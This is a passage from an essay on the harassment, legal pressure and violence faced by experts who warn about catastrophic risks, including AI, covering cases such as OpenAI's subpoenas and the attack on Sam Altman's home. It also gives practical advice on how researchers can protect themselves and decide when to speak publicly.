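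NTI responded with a page of questions and answers. The organisation had picked monkeypox from a range of options its advisers offered, partly because the virus differed from the one that causes Covid-19. The danger was already publicly known, because Nigeria had been dealing with an outbreak since 2017 and Britain and the United States had both found cases in 2021. NTI called the timing "purely a coincidence". In *A Year of Unprecedented Urgency*, it wrote that it had become "the target of harassment and accusations", but gave no details of the harassment. Reuters and Newsweek published corrections, but three months later many Facebook posts were still repeating the claim, according to Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022).

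The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks. People who design these exercises choose diseases that might plausibly break out and usually set the story a year or two ahead. If organisations run 20 such exercises in a decade, and each has a 5 per cent chance of resembling a real outbreak soon afterwards, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. People then share links to that exercise and ignore the rest. Conspiracy theorists had already made the same accusation about Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019, a few months before most people heard of Covid-19.

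NTI's experience suggests that experts can look like culprits when their warnings resemble later events too closely, just as they can look like alarmists when their warnings never come true. More cautious wording would probably not have helped, because NTI had said only that governments were badly prepared for any pandemic and had made no predictions.

### The dispute over Covid-19's origin

Scientists who worked with coronaviruses faced a more serious accusation than the organisers of Event 201, who had only imagined a pandemic. These scientists were accused of causing one through their research. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that looked for animal viruses that might infect people, had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In April 2020 President Trump said his government would end the grant, and the National Institutes of Health terminated it a week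 later. Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, has said he received death threats.

Some of the pressure on EcoHealth was ordinary accountability. In January 2023 a government inspector general found that officials had terminated the grant improperly, but also that EcoHealth had submitted a required report on its experiments almost two years late. Two years later, the US health department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years. Nobody has established that the research started the pandemic. People may reasonably demand to know how safely a laboratory handled its viruses, even though the answer may end someone's career, but this does not excuse death threats.

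Virologists who argued for a natural origin have also reported threats, as have people on the other side of the dispute. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist in Massachusetts, argued in 2020 that scientists should take the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. Chinese news outlets attacked her ethics and readers called her a race traitor, as Rowan Jacobsen reported in *Boston* magazine that year.

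Most researchers of catastrophic risk will never face this accusation. An astronomer can't cause an asteroid impact, and a physicist who models the smoke from a nuclear war can't start one. The most exposed experts work directly with the danger they warn about, such as virologists who alter viruses and engineers who build advanced AI. If either kind of work caused a disaster, people would look for someone to blame, and a researcher who had publicly described the danger would be easy to find.

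### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, who accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Several non-profits had also criticised its plan to restructure. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents or testimony to at least seven groups that had criticised it, and the groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

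One of them was Encode, which had criticised the restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in August 2025, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. In Calvin's account, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI's demands included all his private communications about SB 53. Calvin told the story only after the governor had signed the bill, because he did not want to distract from it.

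The Midas Project, a one-person organisation run by Tyler Johnston that monitors AI companies, had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) recounts that on the evening of 19 August a roommate texted Johnston that a man was at their door with legal documents. The Midas Project replied that it had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that it had criticised his AI company even more harshly than OpenAI. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the organisation because of news about the subpoena.

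Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had become part of the case by siding with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. He described sending a sheriff's deputy as standard procedure. He added that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on how to harmonise it with other rules.

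This explains some of the demands better than others. If Musk had secretly paid for the criticism, his opponents in court would have good reason to ask about it, so questions about Encode's funding were fair. An advocate's messages about a transparency bill seem less relevant to Musk's lawsuit. But lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so a broad demand doesn't prove they meant to frighten anyone. Opinion inside OpenAI was divided. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

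The intention behind a subpoena may matter less to the recipient than the work of answering it. A large company can draft one in a few hours, while an organisation with one employee may have to stop its research to respond. The subpoenas did not prevent SB 53 from becoming law, and Calvin and Johnston probably reached a larger audience because of them. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the subpoenas unsettled leaders of other non-profits in 2026. A leader who decides not to criticise OpenAI will not announce it.

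### Suing the companies for agreeing with one another

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

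The suit has some logic behind it. If four carmakers agreed to improve their engines more slowly, their customers would get worse cars, and competition law exists partly to prevent that. Amodei had seen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. But American courts want evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives can endorse the same essay within nine hours without having agreed on anything. The law also largely protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy.

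Subscribers could hardly bring the same claim against an independent researcher, who sells no chatbots, but the lawsuit might still affect her. Open letters about AI get much of their influence from the executives who sign them, and after a lawsuit like this, a company's lawyers may advise its chief executive not to sign the next one.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, authorities say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, arrived at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. He had kerosene, a lighter and a document that discussed killing Altman, warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to name other AI executives, according to the federal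 complaint described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

In May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the incident a "property crime, at best". In June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout and might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing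 Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Altman has warned about AI since at least 2015, but the document's writer seems to have been angry with him for building it. The document called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, according to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). The attack is therefore weak evidence that warning the public exposes researchers to violence, and better evidence that experts who work for an AI company attract some of the hostility toward it.

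Staff at other AI companies were worried too. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said somebody was going to kill the executive and he had to let people know. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The Wall Street Journal described it in a report that July on executives who feared for their lives. Taken literally, the man's words were a warning, but a guard can find it hard to tell a threat from a tip or a delusion.

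### Who blamed the warnings

Within two days, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). Altman himself first pointed to a critical magazine article and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation of him days earlier. He later took back some of his comments about the article, *The Verge* reported.

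The most detailed accusation came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm. She accepted that campaigners such as Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, had never advocated violence. But in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) reported her argument that hearing that extinction is imminent can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Garry's List, an opinion site, blamed Yudkowsky in particular, quoting his statement in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

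If such statements incite violence, the heads of the AI companies share the blame. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The column adds that this does not mean he deserved to be attacked, and raises the question of what it would mean to calm the rhetoric if the people building the technology still believe what they have said about it.

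PauseAI, an international campaign to halt the most advanced AI development, described its connection with the accused in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI said that he had held no role and attended no events. Garry's List replied that the group had given him six "community roles" and deleted his messages after the attack. Both accounts of his role may be accurate, because a role on Discord can be little more than a label beside a member's name. PauseAI admitted that a moderator had begun deleting the messages, as usually happens after a ban, but had stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them.

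Stop AI, a smaller group that blockades and protests at AI companies, had briefer contact with him. He joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in its headquarters after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders had threatened to murder people there. The founder had reportedly proposed abandoning non-violence and had allegedly assaulted a colleague during the dispute. Stop AI warned the large AI companies and made a public statement. This episode supports Weiss-Blatt's worry better than the Altman case does, because it involved a leader of the movement rather than someone who posted about once every three weeks.

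### What can be said about cause

If the document is Moreno-Gama's, warnings about extinction clearly influenced what he wrote. The Soufan Center, which studies security and extremism, thought his online activity showed an interest in AI safety turning into fear of extinction and then into support for martyrdom. That sequence doesn't establish whether he would have attacked someone anyway. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the warnings may have had more influence on whom he chose than on whether he became violent, because delusions often reflect fears common in the surrounding culture. No court has yet decided what he did or why.

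Nearly everyone who hears these warnings does nothing violent, but that doesn't entirely absolve the people who give them. Suppose that 100 million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and that this gives each of them a 1 in 50 million chance of attacking somebody in the following year. The expected number of attacks would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86 per cent. No survey or experiment could detect an effect that small in any individual. By the same reasoning, a single attack is very weak evidence of whether a particular speech or book was reckless, and a true warning could still save far more people than it endangers.

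People have also turned violent over AI for reasons other than talk of extinction. On 6 April, four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres in a year. In the angry posts that The Soufan Center examined, people mostly complained about electricity bills, the concentration of wealth and politicians who ignored them. Local officials would probably be in about as much danger if researchers stopped mentioning extinction.

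Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He warned that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment. PauseAI similarly argues in its own defence that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This fits the research on fear, which finds that frightened people need something useful to do. It is unknown whether belonging to a campaign makes a violent person less dangerous, and the two men connected with these groups are evidence that it doesn't always.

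Safety researchers quickly condemned the attack, some partly on practical grounds. According to a list compiled by The AI Daily Brief, David Krueger wrote that violence would backfire, and Soares wrote that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. Another commentator on the list objected that thinking violence ineffective is different from not wanting it. This is a good objection, because someone who accepts only the practical argument has no reason to hold back once convinced that their own plan would work. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, called violence wrong whatever the cause. Covarrubias did not think the field was to blame, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action.

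Peaceful campaigners immediately came under suspicion after the attack. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she then had to divide her time between that work and questions about a man she did not know. She said she felt "really smeared". Some members of Stop AI worried that people would associate them with the attack.

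### Critics inside the field

The attacks by conspiracy theorists, company lawyers and angry strangers came from outside the field. The field's own critics have also described pressure from within it, but their accounts are harder to check because most of what they describe happened in private.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once contributed to the field and is now among its harshest critics, has attacked longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. Torres has reported harassment and threats of physical violence as a result. Some of the people Torres criticises say Torres misrepresents their views and attacks individuals unfairly, which Torres rejects. Who is right in that dispute does not settle whether the threats took place. An anonymous threat is also weak evidence of how researchers in the field treat their critics, since it could have come from any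 stranger following the quarrel online.

At the end of 2021, Cremer and Kemp released *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the field's methods and its neglect of democracy. Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They said some reviewers accused them of bad intentions, and some tried to stop the paper from being published, largely for fear of offending the field's main funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding.

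Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that many other reviewers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper. Some critical reviewers argued that the field was already diverse and open to criticism. Cremer and Kemp also admitted that they did not know whether the fears about money were justified. William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, to which many of those funders belong, replied publicly that Cremer and Kemp's experience pained him. He invited people who wanted to write thorough criticism of the movement's ideas to ask him for funding.

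They mostly described professional pressure, and some of the reviewers may simply have thought the paper was poor. Authors often feel that referees demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions, and sometimes they are right. Fear of losing funding can silence people even if no funder has ever punished anyone. It is also harder to expose than OpenAI's subpoena, which Calvin could publish and journalists could ask the company to explain. A researcher who drops a paper because a mentor has guessed what a donor might dislike has no such document to publish, and the donor may never learn that it happened. MacAskill's offer addressed such guesses directly, but a junior researcher cannot know from one influential person's promise what the next grant committee will think. Many people in the movement privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves, and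 some who agreed with its arguments asked not to be named.

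## What protects experts, and how can they choose when to speak?

Anonymity protected the people who privately agreed with Cremer and Kemp, but an expert who testifies or goes on television has to give her name. She can still reduce the harm, mostly by taking a few steps before anyone attacks her. The advice comes largely from people who have helped harassed researchers, and hardly anyone has tested it. *Scholars Under Attack*, by Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues, lists the shortage of evidence on whether institutional support works among the main gaps in research on hostility towards science.

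### Before speaking

An expert can start by asking who might object to her. *Risky Research*, a guide by Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues for people who study the internet, lists four sources of danger: a politically charged subject, findings that challenge technology companies, the researcher's identity and her visibility. A well-known woman who criticises AI companies may face all four.

The risk of speaking out also depends on the expert's circumstances. A professor with a permanent post can spend a month dealing with an attack and keep her job, but a researcher whose contract ends soon may not be able to. A rare surname makes it easy for strangers to find an expert's parents. Her students and junior co-authors may have less protection than she does, which is a good reason to consult them before she publicises joint work.

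Next, she can search for herself online. Sokolovska (2025), in *Tackling hostility towards scientists*, a collection of guidelines from a German research project, suggests combining one's name with a home town, workplace or date of birth, using several search engines and looking past the first page of results. The search may turn up an old CV with a phone number or a university page that lists her office hours. In the United States, data brokers also publish home addresses. She can ask each broker to remove hers, or pay a company roughly $130 to $180 a year to do it. Anyone who lives with her also needs to have their records removed, since they show the same address. In Germany, she can ask her local authority to block access to her entry in the residents' register, but she has to give a reason.

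These steps work equally well for a virologist and a specialist on nuclear war. They work best when taken before an interview, because afterwards people may already have copied the expert's address. Journalists and officials still need to reach her, so she can give them a separate email address and phone number that she can abandon if necessary.

A more doubtful suggestion from Marwick and colleagues is that researchers discuss risky work on private accounts and computers, because anyone can request a public university's emails under freedom of information law. They admit that this may break university rules. It also offers little protection against a subpoena, as Nathan Calvin found when OpenAI demanded his private communications about SB 53. An expert who asks companies and governments to be open about danger would also look bad if people learned that she had moved her own messages to avoid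 disclosure.

Finally, the expert and her employer should agree who will answer reporters, who will read her inbox and who will call the police if she is threatened outside working hours. They can also draft a statement of support in advance, because a manager who first hears about an interview from an angry caller has only minutes to decide whether to defend it. Whoever answers the office phone should know not to tell callers where she is.

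### During an attack

Threatening messages are most urgent when they reveal private knowledge about an expert, such as when she leaves the office. If a threat is serious and immediate, the guidelines Sokolovska edited advise her to tell the police at once and not to make the threat public.

Otherwise she should start by taking a screenshot that shows the original post, the threat, the date and time, the platform and the address of the sender's profile. She should do this before reporting the threat to the platform, because the police may be unable to recover it once the platform deletes it. But leaving a call for violence online can inspire copycats, so she should report it soon. In Germany, she has three months from learning of an offence such as an insult to file a criminal complaint.

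She can turn off notifications and have a colleague go through her inbox, save the threats in a separate folder and answer the phone. The colleague can also pass on the one message among the 600 emails that points out a real mistake in the soot model. Several people should take turns, since reading abuse is unpleasant even when it is aimed at somebody else. The university communicators whom Mede and Volk interviewed face backlash of their own.

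According to Erasmus Magazine's *Universities set up hotline for harassed scientists*, Dutch universities agreed to report threats, violence, stalking, break-ins and theft to the police by default, so that victims don't have to decide whether reporting is worthwhile. This makes sense in a country where only a handful of people may be responsible for many of the threats. But the victim should still have a say because, as Marwick and colleagues point out, contact with the police can be frightening or risky for people from groups that suffer police discrimination.

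Institutions usually tell researchers not to respond to attacks. Marwick and colleagues think silence can be a mistake when hostile strangers spread false claims, because rumours become harder to correct as they circulate. They suggest that researchers quickly publish their own account without addressing the attackers. NTI did much the same with its questions and answers about monkeypox, which at least let people check the conspiracy theory.

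They give nearly the opposite advice to a researcher whose accusers are colleagues or political allies. She should consider whether her accusers are right, and apologise if they are. If they aren't, she should probably stay silent and let people both sides trust speak for her, because a defensive statement tends to make things worse. This may be sensible if somebody accuses her of mistreating a student, but it is poor advice for a dispute about a risk estimate, where colleagues deserve an answer and silence would look like a concession.

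Sokolovska cites research in which people found scientists less credible when hateful comments appeared beneath their posts. Deleting such comments or asking supporters to post friendly ones may therefore help. Turning comments off stops the abuse on that page, but critics may call it censorship and continue elsewhere.

### Help afterwards, and who can get it

Once the messages slow down, the expert may need a lawyer, a therapist or better locks. Prosecutions are slow, and the law varies by country. German law, for example, protects people against some insults that count as free speech in the United States. In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive against lawsuits meant mainly to intimidate critics, and gave member states until 2026 to put it into national law.

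Some countries have services that combine different kinds of help. The Dutch service, WetenschapVeilig (SafeScience), opened in November 2022. The country's universities, main research funder and academy of sciences founded it, according to Utrecht University's *National platform for threatened scientists launched*. A researcher can call an emergency number at any hour or file a report online. The service forwards the report to her employer, who promises to contact her within one working day and then puts her in touch with security specialists, lawyers or other experts, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Website and hotline for academics under threat* (2022). The service also works with the police and public prosecutors, according to IO+.

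Germany's Scicomm-Support has run a telephone line since mid-2023, as Goddar (2025) reported in *You are not alone*. Experienced science communicators answer it every day from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., and callers can also get legal advice and counselling. Wandt and Küter (2026), in *Scicomm-Support*, describe the service as free, confidential and open to researchers and communications staff at universities and other research institutions. Callers can remain anonymous. They can call before they are attacked, because the staff also advise people who are planning a potentially contentious publication or event, according to Universität Hamburg's *Was tun bei Hate speech?*.

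But the service only helps with attacks related to science communication. Julia Wandt told Forschung & Lehre (2024) that it refers people elsewhere over matters such as abuse of power. It therefore might not cover the pressure from reviewers and funders that Cremer and Kemp described.

The Researcher Support Consortium in the United States publishes a toolkit for researchers and their institutions. It recommends that universities form a team of administrators, security staff and communications specialists before anyone needs it. Independent researchers have no such staff to bring together.

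Nobody has shown how well any of these services work. SafeScience had received nine reports when Times Higher Education wrote about its launch, and a few dozen scientists had used it by December 2023, according to Cursor's *Universities*. Dutch universities thought these cases were only the "tip of the iceberg". The figures are evidence that some researchers want help, but they don't measure whether those who used the service were safer or kept speaking in public afterwards.

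Comparing people who call a hotline with people who don't could be badly misleading about whether the hotline helps. Suppose that all severely attacked researchers call, and that this cuts the share who give up public work from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. Suppose that no mildly attacked researchers call, and 10 per cent of them give up. Callers would then be three times as likely to give up as non-callers, even though the hotline had halved their rate. It would be fairer to introduce a hotline at some universities earlier than at others and compare all the attacked staff in the two groups, whether or not they called.

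The best evidence so far comes from users and other victims. Roland Pierik, a legal philosopher who received many threats after supporting compulsory vaccination, told Times Higher Education that a university team that finds and pays for a lawyer "takes away most of the stress". He also thought a national service could notice when one person was behind several complaints and give the police a stronger case. Many researchers evidently need guidance. In the German survey that found nearly half of researchers had experienced hostility, 45 per cent said they hadn't known how to deal with attacks, and junior researchers said so more often than professors.

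### Why employers fail their staff

A university that encourages its staff to speak in public should help them if they are attacked for it. German universities also have a legal duty to protect their professors' lives, health and honour, although this does not automatically include paying their legal costs. At a Berlin workshop described in Henschel's (2025) *When scientists are targeted, what helps?*, researchers and communicators said that many universities did too little. They blamed shortages of money and staff, and rules that required an incident to be serious before anyone could report it. Some believed that institutions tolerated harassers who brought in funding. Researchers in one interview study said that most of their practical help came from colleagues, and that legal departments were "not very supportive".

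Employers and researchers also want different things. University lawyers work for the university, so they may tell a doctoral student to stop studying a contentious subject to avoid a lawsuit. The student may lose three years' work, with little effect on the university. A press office may fear that defending a researcher will prolong negative coverage. Some institutions have publicly distanced themselves from staff under attack. Marwick and colleagues warn that this can make the abuse look justified and encourage more.

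Many experts on catastrophic risk work for small non-profits, like GCRI and The Midas Project, that might want to help them but can't. A service that forwards reports to an expert's employer is also of little use to experts who are their own employers. German research institutes outside universities have no explicit legal duty to protect researchers from attacks, though they can adopt their own rules or make an agreement with a university.

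People who work alone can be especially vulnerable. Lisa-Maria Kellermayr, an Austrian doctor with her own practice, spent more than €100,000 on security after opponents of vaccination threatened her. She died by suicide in July 2022.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) offers independent researchers support in a crisis, whether or not they are members, and can find lawyers who will check a publication for defamation for free. It also recommends a helpline for digital attacks run by the campaign group Access Now. These services suit researchers who investigate AI companies better than those who study volcanoes.

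Small organisations could also share the cost of lawyers. Suppose 20 of them each have a 5 per cent chance a year of needing $50,000 of legal help. They can expect about one case a year, so each could pay $2,500 into a common fund. But the fund would run short if one company targeted several members at once, as OpenAI did with its critics. The members would need a larger reserve, or lawyers who had agreed beforehand to work for free.

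### Sharing the exposure

Experts can also choose a less exposed way to speak. *Protecting expert advice for the public* (2022), a policy briefing for the Royal Society of Canada, argues that researchers should get credit for advising officials or specialists, so that they don't feel obliged to enter risky public forums. The main alternatives to speaking alone have different drawbacks.

| Way of speaking | Who receives the abuse | Reach | Candour |
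|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional statement | The organisation and the staff who read its messages | Often small, because reporters prefer a person | Cautious, because colleagues have to agree on it |
| Joint letter | The signatories, though not equally | Large if famous people sign | Leaves out individual doubts |
| Trained spokesperson | Mostly the spokesperson | Almost as large as the expert's own | Limited by what the spokesperson knows |
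| Written evidence | The author, if the committee publishes her name | Few readers, but some may be decision-makers | High, because she can include every caveat |

An institutional statement protects individual experts only if it doesn't focus on one of them. Universities often explain research through a scientist's childhood or hobbies, which draws attention to the person and makes personal attacks easier. When the subject is contentious, the press office would do better to describe the evidence and the team.

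Abuse over a joint letter falls unevenly on its signatories. If 30 signatories receive 300 hostile messages in total, the average is ten each, but if half go to the best-known signatory, she gets 150 and the others get about five each. Organisers should therefore ask before putting anyone's name first, and offer the most visible people help managing their inboxes.

A spokesperson takes on the risk instead of the researcher, which is reasonable if the spokesperson has a secure job, training and the freedom to refuse. Marwick and colleagues suggest that senior researchers handle all media inquiries about a risky project and let junior colleagues decide whether to attach their names to published work. Junior researchers may then lose credit they need for their next job, so the senior researcher should offer to name them each time.

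Written evidence allows the most careful answer but often takes too long. A submission that reaches a parliamentary committee in March can't correct a rumour that spread in January. Submissions also stay online, where someone may quote a single sentence from one years later.

### A live interview during an outbreak

Suppose a junior biosecurity researcher has eight months left on her contract at a five-person non-profit. She studies how laboratories prevent leaks of dangerous viruses. A new respiratory virus has killed 40 people in a city with a virology institute, and at two in the afternoon a television producer asks her to appear live at seven. The producer wants to know whether the virus escaped from the institute.

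Many viewers will think that an institute in the same city proves there was a leak, and she could explain why it doesn't. If half of all large cities have such an institute, its presence at most doubles the odds of a leak, so a leak that was unlikely before would still be unlikely. She could also explain what investigators should look for in the institute's records. An appearance might help her career, and no editor can cut her caveats from a live broadcast, although anyone can cut them from a clip later.

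How much good she would do depends on who would appear in her place. Viewers gain little from her taking the risk if the producer would otherwise invite an experienced virologist who knows the same facts, but much more if the alternative is a commentator who has already decided that the institute is guilty.

Speaking out could harm her badly. People on both sides of the argument about Covid-19's origin reported threats, and some harassed researchers suffer serious distress. Her home address is online, and she can't get it removed in five hours. Her employer has no security staff, and she may need a new job within the year. The presenter may also ask about vaccines or school closures, which are outside her expertise, and she would have seconds to decide what to say.

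Before answering, she should ask the producer who else will appear, what the questions will be, whether the station will post clips and whether she could record the interview instead. She should also ask her director whether he would go on in her place. If he has a secure post, he is less likely than she is to lose his livelihood over the interview. He would miss some technical details, but she could brief him that afternoon. Even if he has done many interviews, that experience wouldn't spare him abuse. After South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, a scientist with long experience of public communication and a less experienced one both faced a backlash, according to Fähnrich and colleagues.

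The non-profit could also send the producer half a page of questions and answers under its own name, including the point about the odds, for the presenter to use that evening. Later, once the researcher had removed her address and agreed a plan with her employer, she could record an interview. She could also submit written evidence if there was an official inquiry.

On these facts, she should turn down the live slot and offer the director and the written answers instead. If the director were unavailable and the likely replacement were the commentator, she would have good reason to accept, provided she wanted to and a colleague could take over her inbox that night. In that case, she should prepare a sentence for the question she can't answer: "I don't know where this virus came from, and nobody has enough evidence yet." She could also arrange to stay with a friend for a few days and leave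 her notifications off.

If she declines, her employer should not hold it against her. She can still ring the producer before seven to explain why having an institute in the same city is weak evidence of a leak, and ask the programme not to use her name.
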